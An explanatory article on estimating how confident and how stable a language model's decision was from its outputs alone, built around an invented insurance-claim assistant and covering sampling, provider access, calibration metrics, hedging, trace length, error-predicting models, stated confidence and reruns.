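# Estimating how confident and how stable a language model's decision was from its outputs alone

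## What a recorded output leaves out

A large language model is a computer program that takes an input, called a prompt, and generates a text reply one small piece at a time. Organisations use these models to make or draft decisions, such as which applicant to interview, which transaction to block or which claim to pay, and they usually keep only the reply. That record leaves out the other replies the model could have given to the same prompt and how probable each of them was.

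Uncertainty estimation, also called uncertainty quantification, is the part of machine learning that tries to recover this missing information, or at least to put a number on how far to trust an answer. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, mention systems that use such a number to decline to answer, look for outside evidence, pass the query to a stronger model or hand the case to a person. They also compared 24 methods that work from outputs alone, on four models and four question-answering set-ups, and none performed best in every case. Anyone choosing among these methods has to know what each one measures, which depends on how the text was produced.

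### The claim

In the invented example used throughout, a household insurer has an assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant receives the policy, the claim form and a surveyor's notes, and is instructed to write a letter with one of three decisions: pay, refuse, or refer the claim to a human handler. A householder claims for a ceiling that rain ruined during a storm. The policy covers storm damage but excludes gradual deterioration, and the surveyor noted that some tiles had slipped, possibly years earlier. The file holds one letter, with the decision "pay". Two months later, an auditor wants to know whether that decision was right, whether the assistant would reach it again, and whether the policy allowed only one answer.

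### How a model draws a text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a decoding procedure picks one, and the chosen token is added to the text that the next step depends on. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) splits this process into two parts: a sequence of probability distributions that the model computes from the input and its parameters, and a decoding function that turns the sequence into one output.

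Certainty was easier to estimate for older classifiers. A program that sorts photographs into ten categories produces one probability distribution over ten labels, and the largest probability can serve as a rough measure of certainty. A language model produces a new distribution at every token, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, and the set of possible replies has no practical limit.

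Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. If the model's raw score for token *i* is $z_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose the letter has reached the word that settles the claim, and at temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.60 for "pay", 0.25 for "refuse" and 0.15 for "refer". At temperature 0.5 they become 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. At temperature 2 they become 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23. As the temperature approaches 0, "pay" takes everything. The raw scores are the same in every case. An assistant running near temperature 0 could therefore produce "pay" time after time although "refuse" had a quarter of the probability at temperature 1, and the repetition would mostly reflect the setting. (Two related settings, top_k and top_p, cut off the improbable tail before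 the draw. The former keeps the *k* likeliest tokens, the latter the smallest set whose probabilities add up to *p*.)

The probability of a complete letter is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If every token in a 200-token letter had a probability of 0.9, the letter as a whole would have a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. That figure is useless to the auditor, since a letter with different pleasantries and the same decision would have done as well. The quantity of interest is a sum over every letter *y* that grants the claim:

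$$P(\text{pay} \mid x) = \sum_{y:\, d(y)=\text{pay}} P(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is the claim file and *d(y)* is the decision in letter *y*. The saved letter is a single draw from this distribution. It carries some evidence about P(pay), though very little. An auditor who starts with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then sees one "pay", should move the expected value from 1/2 to 2/3, and there remains one chance in four that the true value lies below 1/2.

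### Four kinds of discarded alternative

A discarded alternative is an answer, line of reasoning or candidate that the system produced, or could have produced, but that nobody kept. The four kinds differ in whether anyone could still recover them.

*Tokens not drawn.* Some interfaces return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position, so a reader could see "refuse: 0.25" beside the chosen "pay". Each probability is conditional on the text already written, so it is easy to misread as the probability of that decision over all runs. Suppose the model's reasoning treats the slipped tiles as harmless in 60% of runs, which leads to "pay" 99% of the time, and as the cause of the leak in the other 40%, which leads to "refuse" 99% of the time. The word "pay" in the saved letter would then show a probability of 0.99, although P(pay) over all runs would be about 0.60.

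A recorded output leaves out the other answers the model could have given to the same prompt. The model never generated them, so no log can contain them. Someone with access to the model can only run the prompt again and count the answers. Ou and colleagues note that even when the outcomes agree, a model's reasoning can vary from run to run and can contradict itself.

*Reasoning that is hidden or summarised.* Many current models write a long working text before the reply, and the provider withholds it. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide whose examples use GPT-5.5, a sample response has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so a saved reply would preserve only 162. OpenAI says the model considers multiple approaches in the hidden tokens, so they may well have included a rejected decision in full. The software developer Armin Ronacher wrote in August 2026 that this reasoning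 is ordinary generated text that a parser routes into a separate stream. Customers can get a summary instead. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, states that the visible text in a Claude "thinking" block is always a summary of the reasoning, and in older documentation for its Claude 4 models it adds that a different model writes the summary. If the summary omits a reading that the model tried and dropped, the auditor cannot tell.

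*Candidates that a surrounding system rejected.* An assistant may consist of several model calls and a rule for choosing among the results. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a "pro mode" that applies more model work to a request before returning a single final answer, but does not specify whether that work includes complete answers that are discarded. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announce, under 9 October, workflows in which a program runs many agents in phases and combines their results. An insurer that built its own selection step had the rejected letters on its servers and could have kept them at little cost. Selection also makes the final letter a sample from the whole system rather than from a single model call. If P(pay) for one call is 0.60 and the system drafts nine letters and follows the majority, "pay" will hold an outright majority about 73% of the time,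 and this figure describes the assistant better than the 60% for a single call.

### What the providers expose

How much of this an outsider can recover depends on their access to the model. Black-box access allows someone to send inputs and read output text. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal states. Wang and Zhang use only these two categories and treat token probabilities as white-box information, but interfaces that return token probabilities without internal states are common enough to warrant a separate category, grey-box access. The level of access determines which methods are usable. Ou and colleagues list semantic entropy, a measure of how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings, as a white-box method, while Wang and Zhang list it as black-box. Both classifications are defensible because one version of the measure weights the answers by their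 token probabilities and another only counts them.

Commercial access to token probabilities and sampling settings narrowed in 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature, top_p and the token-probability options from any request with reasoning switched on. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, and the instruction's wording implies that they still accept these options in that mode.

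Anthropic has made similar changes. It launched Claude Fable 5.2, on which thinking is always on, on 9 November 2026, and tells developers not to set a temperature for it. The model also returns an error for "prefill", a technique in which the developer writes the start of the reply and the model continues immediately from there. Code that relied on either feature with Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5. Some older models are less restricted. A release note of 3 November refers to requests that set a non-default temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

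Models with downloadable weights let users record the most. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the gpt-oss models output their raw reasoning in a separate channel, which OpenAI's hosted models don't do. Anyone who runs the weights can also see every token probability and fully control how tokens are sampled.

| Model | Token probabilities | Temperature | Continuation from supplied text | Reasoning |
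|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | None described | Summary at most |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off | Yes, by implication | Yes, by implication | None described | None produced |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None announced | No | No | Summary at most |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | None announced | Can return an error | Can return an error | Omitted by default, summary on request |
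| gpt-oss on one's own hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Raw text |

Two of these entries are inferred from what the documentation leaves out. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes assistant messages as earlier replies and does not mention completing an unfinished one. Anthropic's release notes from late September to 9 November 2026 announce no option for token probabilities. A test request is the quickest way to find out whether either feature is supported, especially as OpenAI warns that parameter support differs from model to model.

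Auditors can also lose access to a model when its provider retires it. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and Anthropic plans to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. If the insurer's assistant ran on one of these models, an auditor who arrives in January will still have the letter but won't be able to rerun the model.

### Confidence, stability, robustness and ambiguity

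When people call a model "sure" of an answer, they may mean any of several things that an auditor needs to distinguish. *Confidence* is an estimate of the probability that a given answer is correct. *Stability* is the probability that the same system, asked again, reaches the same decision. *Robustness* is whether the decision stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. *Ambiguity* is a property of the question, which is ambiguous if its wording allows more than one defensible answer.

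Suppose the policy has an endorsement on its last page that excludes roofs more than forty years old, this roof is fifty, and the assistant overlooks the endorsement every time. A hundred reruns would produce a hundred letters wrongly granting the claim. The decision would be perfectly stable, but a good confidence estimate would be close to zero. Stability can also be low when confidence should be high, as when the assistant reaches "pay" in only 55 runs out of 100 on a claim where paying is plainly right.

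Researchers draw this distinction but often set it aside in practice. Wang and Zhang separate an uncertainty score, U(x), which describes how unstable the model's behaviour is for an input, from a confidence score, C(x, y), which concerns one particular answer. Kang and colleagues likewise separate scores for a query from scores for a query and answer together. But to compare methods on one scale, Wang and Zhang convert instability into confidence by a rule under which lower instability always means higher confidence. This works to the extent that wrong answers vary more than right ones, and in the case of the overlooked endorsement the wrong answers don't vary at all.

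A decision can be perfectly stable across reruns of one prompt without being robust to changes in that prompt. The assistant might pay in every rerun when the surveyor's notes come before the claim form and refuse in every rerun when they come after it. Rerunning only the original prompt would not reveal this. A decision can also be unstable but robust to reordering, as when the split between "pay" and "refuse" is 60–40 in every order.

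If the policy had no endorsement and didn't specify whether "storm damage" includes rain that entered through tiles already out of place, two competent handlers could disagree. An assistant that paid half the time and refused the other half would be unstable even though it had missed no fact. A second assistant that always adopted the generous reading would be perfectly stable, but a reader couldn't tell from its stability that the policy supports both answers.

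Kang and colleagues classify ambiguity as *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the data and which further training cannot remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and training can reduce it. Training the assistant on the insurer's endorsements might fix the oversight about old roofs, but an undefined term in the policy stays undefined until somebody redrafts it. Ou and colleagues consider the two-way split too crude and trace uncertainty to four sources: the input, the parameters, the token distributions and the decoding. Their input category, however, includes both ambiguous wording and sensitivity to paraphrase. An auditor has reason to separate these, since ambiguous wording calls for a clearer policy and sensitivity to paraphrase calls for a better assistant.

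### Checking a confidence score

A confidence score is only as good as its record on decisions that someone has checked for correctness. There are several ways to measure that record, and they can give very different results.

*Calibration* is agreement between the reported confidence and the fraction of answers that are correct. Wang and Zhang's ideal is that a decision with a score of *q* has probability *q* of being correct, so about 80% of decisions with a score of 0.8 should be right. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a confidence of 0.5 on every case gives 0.25. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one,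 with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

Suppose an assistant was right on seven of ten audited claims, and three methods score them. Method A gives 0.8 to five claims, of which the assistant got four right, and 0.6 to the other five, of which it got three right. Method B gives 0.7 to all ten. Method C gives 0.99 to the seven the assistant got right and 0.95 to the three it got wrong.

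| Method | Calibration | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exact (4 of 5 right at 0.8, 3 of 5 at 0.6) | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| B | Exact (7 of 10 right at 0.7) | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | Very poor (0 of 3 right at 0.95) | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Method A has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong decision. The right one scores higher in 8 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong one scores higher in 3. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62.

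Method B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing which claims a human should check, because it assigns the same number to every claim. Rescaling can't fix that. Method C has a worse Brier score than a constant 0.5, but a cut-off at 0.97 would catch every error. If the insurer used C's figure of 0.95 to calculate how much money it stood to lose on a doubtful payment, the result would be badly wrong. Past outcomes can correct C's scores by showing how often decisions with each score were right.

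Ten claims are far too few for real use. These measures describe a scoring method across a population of cases, so none of them can be computed from one letter. They also require each decision to be right or wrong, and an ambiguous claim has no definite right answer.

### What each degree of access permits

An auditor who has only the saved letter can check the stated reasons against the policy. This check is worth doing because it would expose the overlooked endorsement, but it shows almost nothing about how stable the decision was. The auditor also cannot rely much on the letter's tone. Wang and Zhang caution that expressions of confidence may reflect a communication style the model learned in training.

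With black-box access, the auditor can also run experiments, such as rerunning the claim and counting the decisions, reordering or rewording the documents, requesting a probability alongside the decision, and resubmitting the claim with the disputed term defined each way. These experiments require the original prompt, model version and settings, so the auditor can't run most of them if the insurer stored only the letter. If the provider fixes the temperature, the auditor can still measure how often the decision recurs at that setting, which is the figure the auditor needs if the assistant ran at the same setting.

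Grey-box access shows the competing tokens within a single run, but each token's probability depends on the text before it. If a provider lets users supply text for the model to continue, they can restart the letter or the reasoning partway through and see where the decision became fixed. Some black-box interfaces have offered this too.

White-box access gives the full next-token distribution at every step, the internal states and, for a model such as gpt-oss, the raw reasoning. Ou and colleagues list this access as a requirement for Bayesian and ensemble methods, which estimate how the answer would vary across plausible settings of the parameters. An insurer can have it for an assistant that it runs on its own machines. The insurer cannot get this access afterwards for a letter from a closed model, since running the same claim through gpt-oss would measure that model's behaviour instead.

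## Reading a single output and asking the model about it

In the claim example, the auditor may start with only one letter granting the claim. If the assistant wrote that the ceiling damage "appears to be" the result of the storm, a human reader would take the phrase as a sign of doubt, and a flat statement as a sign of confidence. Researchers have measured how reliable these signs are in language models, both in finished answers and in the reasoning text that some models write first.

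### Hedging in a finished answer

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied unprompted hedges. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one without the name or thing the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". Two of the researchers marked the answers and coded the wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified or assertive. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but few answers were hedged. Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and hedging predicted errors little better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

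The auditor can use these results to adjust the estimated probability of an error. The models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so a hedge multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.2 and the absence of one multiplies them by about 0.85. If the assistant gets one claim in five wrong and hedges at these rates, a hedge in the letter raises the probability of an error from 20% to 36%, while the absence of hedges lowers it only to 17%.

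The rates may not carry over to letters. The models ran at temperature 0 with an instruction to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging, and an insurer's instructions about tone could have just as much effect. It is also hard to say what counts as a hedge. The two raters agreed only moderately at first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again.

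The incomplete questions are closer to the auditor's problem. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of them and guessed on the rest, mentioning an assumption or a missing detail in only 27 of 471 guesses. They hedged wrong guesses about as often as wrong answers to complete questions. If the assistant had to choose a meaning for "storm damage", it may well have written the letter without mentioning the choice.

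### Hedging in the reasoning

Words of doubt are more informative in a reasoning trace, the working text that a model writes before its reply. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count two kinds of phrase in a trace *T*: hedges, *h(T)*, such as "maybe" and "not sure", and checks, *v(T)*, such as "let me check" and "substitute back". They then compute a hedge-to-verify ratio:

$$\text{HVR}(T) = \frac{h(T)}{v(T) + 1}$$

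If the assistant's reasoning had three hedges about the slipped tiles and one check against the policy, the ratio would be 3/2 = 1.5. With five checks, it would be 3/6 = 0.5. The rationale is that a model that goes on to check a doubt has often settled it. Models differ in vocabulary, so Pandey and colleagues build a separate phrase list for each model from 90 of its traces, without needing to know which answers were right.

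Pandey and colleagues tested the ratio on seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Its average AUROC was 0.75, which rose to 0.79 when they added the confidence that the model stated when asked. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and the answers that followed them were right 96.1% of the time, against roughly 80% over all the questions. The researchers reviewed the 54 errors in this group and attributed 46 to faulty answer keys, format mismatches or ambiguous questions, which would put the accuracy at 99.4%. But they reviewed only answers marked wrong, so the review could only raise the figure, and 96.1% is the safer one to use. It is an open question whether that accuracy would hold for a claims letter, where nobody supplies a list of options.

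Three of the seven models returned only a summary of their reasoning. Of these summaries, 35.4% contained no hedges, compared with 17.7% of full traces, presumably because summarising removed some hedges. The rule still worked for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in 98.1% of the cases where its summary had no hedges. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced only seven such summaries and answered correctly in four of those cases. An insurer that relies on this rule therefore has to test it on the model it uses, and test it again if the provider changes its summarising method.

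Longer traces can contain more hedges, so a raw count might only reflect length. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), a regression that controlled for length found more hedges per thousand characters on wrong trials in one of two tasks. In the other task, the difference could not be distinguished from zero.

### How long the reasoning was

A saved record may include the length of the reasoning even when the provider withheld the text, as with the 1,024 reasoning tokens in OpenAI's sample response. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested this length as a measure of confidence, counting shorter traces as more confident, with six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 and ten datasets. On average, length came within 0.02 to 0.03 AUROC of the confidence the models stated when asked, and it worked about as well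 when the prompt did not mention confidence. The two measures also identified partly different errors. Adding them together, after putting both on the same scale, gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons on the larger models.

The length of a response seems to carry information about that particular answer, beyond reflecting how hard the question is. Devic and colleagues report that length remained a strong signal after they controlled for difficulty. They attribute much of it to "forking" tokens, the points where the model spreads its probability over many possible continuations, often at words such as "maybe" and "wait". *ShorterBetter* (2025) compares responses to the same problem, so difficulty cannot explain the difference in length. Its experiment drew ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models and kept the problems that a model had sometimes got right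 and sometimes wrong. On the same problem, wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

Devic and colleagues found no such signal in the models before reasoning training and concluded that the training creates it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for models with reasoning training and 0.878 for models without it, and the best result came from Gemma-3-27B, a model without reasoning training. The paper argues that length becomes informative when a task allows solutions of very different lengths.

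In the same experiments, length transferred worst of all the signals. When the researchers applied it to a benchmark other than the one they had fitted it on, the AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220, depending on the model. The relationship between length and performance can even reverse. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models did slightly better with longer reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.5's average score rose from 0.50 on its shortest quarter of traces to 0.58 on its longest.

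So the auditor can't interpret a trace of 1,024 tokens without knowing the trace lengths for other storm claims that the same assistant handled and somebody checked. Even with those lengths, the auditor could conclude little about one case. *U-Space* (2026) reports that, on four benchmarks, the median trace for wrong answers was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median trace for right answers, but the lengths overlapped too much for length to be a sufficient measure for a single answer.

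### Training another model to predict errors

Hedges and length are features that a person chose in advance. An alternative is to collect many questions and answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a second model to find whatever features distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of this kind, called APRICOT, in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*. They set a confidence target for each training example and train a second model to predict it from the input and output text alone. The method doesn't require modifying the model that answered the question or having access to its probabilities.

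APRICOT trains a predictor for one answering model, but in *Pinocchio* (September 2026), Hayes, Pal and colleagues train a single predictor on several. They collected 32,419 responses from seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and the much weaker GPT-5-mini, on 20 benchmarks of text and images. They favoured benchmarks on which strong models get between 20% and 80% right, because a predictor learns little from tests that a model almost always passes or fails. The predictor is an 8-billion-parameter language model. It takes the question, the response and optional labels for the benchmark and the answering model, then outputs one of two tokens, meaning "incorrect" or "correct". The confidence is the probability of the "correct" token when only these two tokens are allowed.

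On new questions answered by the same seven models, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.862. On thirteen models that had contributed nothing to its training, it averaged 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which was released after the training. Including weaker models in the training set made a large difference, as the average on unseen models was only 0.649 when Pinocchio was trained on just the four strongest.

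These are good results for a method that reads one answer once, but they slightly overstate how well it works. When AUROC is computed over a mixture of benchmarks, a predictor can raise it by recognising that a question comes from a hard benchmark. When Hayes and colleagues computed it within each benchmark, the average was 0.793, and it ranged from 0.958 on LiveBench to 0.557 on one set of expert-level image questions. Removing the labels for benchmark and model lowered the predictor's AUROC by about 0.05. Their data also included refusals and empty responses, labelled as wrong, and a predictor can spot a blank answer without judging any content. In the claim example, this labelling could count against a letter that refers the claim to a human, even when referral is the right decision.

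Insurance claims raise further problems. The predictor cuts questions off at 1,500 characters and responses at 800. A policy with its claim form and surveyor's notes is far longer, so the predictor would not receive an endorsement on the last page and could not detect that an assistant had overlooked it. The probabilities also need correcting for each new model. On four unseen open models, the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy was 0.26. Hayes and colleagues reduced it to between 0.06 and 0.08 by rescaling the scores using 100 labelled examples. The insurer would need a similar number of checked claims, and would first have to confirm that the predictor ranks claims usefully.

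### Difficulty, correctness or certainty

A predictor could get a high AUROC by recognising hard questions and ignoring the answers. In one of several tests for this, Hayes and colleagues left the question blank and supplied only the response, and the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.805. This shows the response contains most of the signal, but the predictor could still be recognising hard questions, since a response usually reveals what the question was about.

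A better test uses the 397 questions that some of the models got right and others got wrong. All the answers to one of these questions share its difficulty, so a predictor that ignored the answers would have an AUROC of 0.5. Pinocchio's was 0.726. The right answers might have come mostly from stronger models that the predictor recognised by their labels, so the researchers also moved answers between models while keeping the labels in place. The predictions still tracked whether the answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.705, although the predictor could still have recognised a model by its style. The predictor also doesn't depend much on hedges, since deleting or inserting words such as "maybe" changed the AUROC by less than 0.02.

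So Pinocchio measures something about the answer as well as the difficulty of the question, but this doesn't show that it measures how certain the answering model was. The answers in these tests come from different models, and a predictor can rank them by plausibility, much as a knowledgeable marker would. If two assistants write the same letter about the ceiling, but one pays in all of 100 reruns and the other in 60, Pinocchio receives identical inputs unless the model is labelled, and must return the same score. That is acceptable for a confidence estimate, since the two letters are equally right or wrong, but the auditor cannot use the score to judge how stable the decision was.

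### Asking for a probability

An auditor who still has access to the model can also ask it. The result is stated confidence: a probability, or a verbal expression of certainty, that the model writes on request. Wang and Zhang describe three formats for the numerical version. The simplest asks for one number with the answer. TopK asks for several candidate answers, each with its own probability. Verbalized probability distribution, or VPD, asks for candidates whose probabilities must add up to 1 and, for open-ended questions, adds the option "none of the above". Here is how each might look for the ceiling claim, with invented figures:

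| Format | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| One number | Pay: 0.85 |
| TopK, with three candidates | Pay: 0.70. Refuse: 0.35. Refer: 0.20 |
| VPD | Pay: 0.55. Refuse: 0.20. Refer: 0.15. None of the above: 0.10 |

The single number doesn't show how the remaining 0.15 is split between "refuse" and "refer". The insurer would like to know, because paying a claim that it should have refused costs more than paying one that it should have referred. TopK gives a probability for each decision, but here they add up to 1.25, even though only one of the three decisions can be right. The auditor could divide each figure by the total, which gives 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16, but this assumes that the model overstated all three in the same proportion, and nothing in the reply supports that assumption.

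VPD removes the problem by making the candidates share a fixed total probability, so a higher probability for "refuse" leaves less for the others. Its last option covers answers missing from the list, such as paying for the ceiling but not the tiles. This option is unnecessary if the insurer allows only three decisions. Wang and Zhang suggest that spreading belief over several candidates helps reduce overconfidence. Spreading belief cannot help with a fact the model has missed, such as the exclusion for old roofs.

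A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I am not very sure." The evaluator then has to convert the phrase into a number by using a fixed table, fitting the conversion to labelled examples, or asking another model to interpret it. Wang and Zhang give 0.3 as a possible value for this phrase, but another reader might reasonably choose 0.4.

Podolak and Verma, in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Forcing it to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more useful, even on simple factual questions. When they gave this reasoning to a separate model and asked it to judge the answer, its estimates were about as reliable as DeepSeek's own. This suggests that DeepSeek's stated confidence is based largely on the written reasoning, so anyone with the trace could try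 to estimate confidence the same way.

Reasoning can also make confidence estimates less reliable. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured the probabilities of answer tokens, rather than stated confidence, in models that process images and text. These probabilities rose on average after reasoning, which the paper attributes to the model's commitment to its own reasoning rather than to better grounds for the answer. The 0.99 for "pay" in the saved letter was high for the same reason.

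### A few round numbers

When models state their confidence, they use very few of the hundred or more possible values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports the confidence Qwen3-32B stated on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews that a model has to label positive or negative. The model used eight distinct values across the whole dataset and stated exactly 95% for over half of its answers. The researchers saw the same pattern with two models on four datasets.

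If the claims assistant behaved like this on 1,000 claims, it would report the same 95% confidence for more than 500 of them. Even if 95% of those decisions were right, an insurer with time to check only 100 of them would have to choose at random. The ties also make methods harder to compare, since the result depends on how the evaluator treats them.

Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend weighting the digits of the stated number by their token probabilities. Suppose the model wrote "95" but had assigned a probability of 0.6 to that value, 0.3 to "90" and 0.1 to "80". The weighted figure would be 92, and a second claim with different probabilities would get a different figure. This method needs no extra runs, but it requires token probabilities, which many current models do not return. An auditor with only black-box access could ask several times and average the replies, which takes more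 runs.

### Whether a model can describe its own alternatives

A probability for each candidate doesn't describe the full range of letters the assistant might have written. In principle, a model could describe that range in a sentence, for example by writing that it would probably pay but might refuse because of the tiles. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether models can do this.

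Their measure, SelfReflect, compares a summary with a large sample of the model's answers. The procedure draws 50 answers to a question, then draws more and hides one word at a time in the additional answers. A second model, the judge, predicts each hidden word twice, once with the summary in view and once with the 50 answers. The two predictions should match if the summary contains the same information as the 50 answers. The score is the average distance between the predictions, so lower is better. In the claim example, suppose the hidden word is the decision, and the decision is "pay" in 30 of the 50 letters. A judge that sees those 50 letters should give "pay" a probability of about 0.6. A judge that sees only the summary "the claim is payable" would give it a much higher probability, and the distance between the two would show that the summary left out the disagreement among the letters.

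Before using the measure, Kirchhof and colleagues checked that it distinguished good summaries from slightly defective ones. It ranked a complete summary above one that left out some possibilities in 94.2% of cases, while another model asked to judge the summaries directly did so in 47.9%.

They then tested sixteen open-weight models on factual questions. Asking a model to summarize all possible answers, with or without reasoning first, did not consistently beat the plain answer it would have given anyway. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the plain answer scored 0.091, the requested summary 0.094 and the summary after reasoning 0.096. Models trained for reasoning did no better. The plain answer is hard to beat because it is already a full summary when a model always gives the same answer, as this Qwen model did on half the questions.

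The replies both overstated and understated how much the sampled answers varied. On 36% of questions, the Qwen model's summary after reasoning listed several possibilities although its sampled answers all agreed. On 46%, the samples contained several answers but the plain reply gave only one. An auditor who asked such a model for its alternatives might therefore be told about a refusal that the model would almost never have written.

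The researchers succeeded when they drew 10 or 20 answers, put them back into the prompt and asked the same model to summarise them. With 20 answers, the score for the largest Qwen2.5 model improved to 84. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof et al., 2026), the published version of the research, likewise found that models could write faithful summaries when given the sampled outputs. The models could therefore describe a spread of answers but had trouble producing it without sampling. The models in the 2025 tests are well behind today's, and stronger ones might do better.

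How accurate such reports seem also depends on what we compare them with. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the confidence expressed in the same traces with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The match was typically worst for the estimate based on sampling repeated answers, which is the one that matters to an auditor interested in stability.

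### Why a later report is not a record

Suppose the auditor pastes the letter into a new conversation and asks how sure the assistant had been. The model generates a report *r* from a new distribution, $P(r \mid x, y, q)$, where *x* is the claim file, *y* the saved letter and *q* the auditor's question. Nobody saved the probabilities used to generate the letter, so the model cannot look them up. If it processes the same file and letter again, it will recompute much the same internal states, so an accurate report is possible in principle. But the SelfReflect results give little reason to expect one, and the new conversation usually lacks the hidden reasoning that led to the letter. If the provider has since replaced the model, a different model will write the report.

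The letter also influences the confidence the model reports. It contains the arguments for paying and perhaps none of the arguments for refusing, although the assistant might have produced those in 40% of runs. A model that has only this letter and the claim file may find the case for payment convincing and report 95%. The auditor would then have a second opinion on a one-sided text. Averaging several such opinions would make the number more stable, but it still wouldn't be a record of the first run.

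An auditor can test how much the letter affects the model's answer by writing a second version that refuses the claim with equally good reasons, then asking about each version in a separate conversation. If the model gives "pay" a 0.9 probability of being correct when shown the first letter, and gives "refuse" the same probability when shown the second, the two estimates cannot both be accurate, and the auditor should put little weight on either.

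## Rerunning the decision and counting the results

If the auditor can still send the claim to the same assistant, they can measure stability directly by having it decide several more times without showing it the first letter. A decision's *answer share* is the fraction of these reruns that reach it. The answer share of "pay" is an estimate of P(pay).

### Setting up the reruns

The auditor first restores the model version, every setting and the full input, including the insurer's instructions, the policy, the claim form and the surveyor's notes in their original order. Tool results are also part of the input. If the assistant looked up the wind speed on the day of the storm, the auditor can supply the stored result to measure how much the model varies by itself, or let the assistant repeat the lookup to measure how much the whole system varies, including the effect of any corrections to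 the weather records since then.

Each rerun needs a fresh context. In a continued conversation, the second letter would depend on the first. Outputs that share an opening stretch of reasoning are also related, and Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, work out the cost. If any two of *n* outputs have correlation $\rho$, then as an estimate of the overall share they are worth only

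$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and this number never exceeds $1/\rho$. In the earlier example, the decision depended almost entirely on whether the reasoning treated the slipped tiles as harmless. Letters that continue from one shared treatment of the tiles have a correlation of about 0.96, so ten of them are worth about one fresh rerun.

The auditor then extracts one decision from each letter, using a rule written down before the first rerun. This is easy with three permitted decisions, but free-text outputs first require a way to decide whether two of them agree. Letters that are cut off at the length limit or never state a decision need a separate category. Leaving them out could distort the shares, because wrong answers often follow longer reasoning, and longer outputs are more likely to be cut off.

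It also helps to count each decision separately, rather than record only whether each rerun matched the saved letter. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 responses, eight of them correct and identical, from which a system draws nine and takes the most frequent answer. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. The same problem could arise with the claim file. If a log shows only that four of ten reruns matched "pay", the other six could all be "refuse", which would then be the most frequent decision, or they could be three refusals and three referrals, which would leave "pay" as the most frequent.

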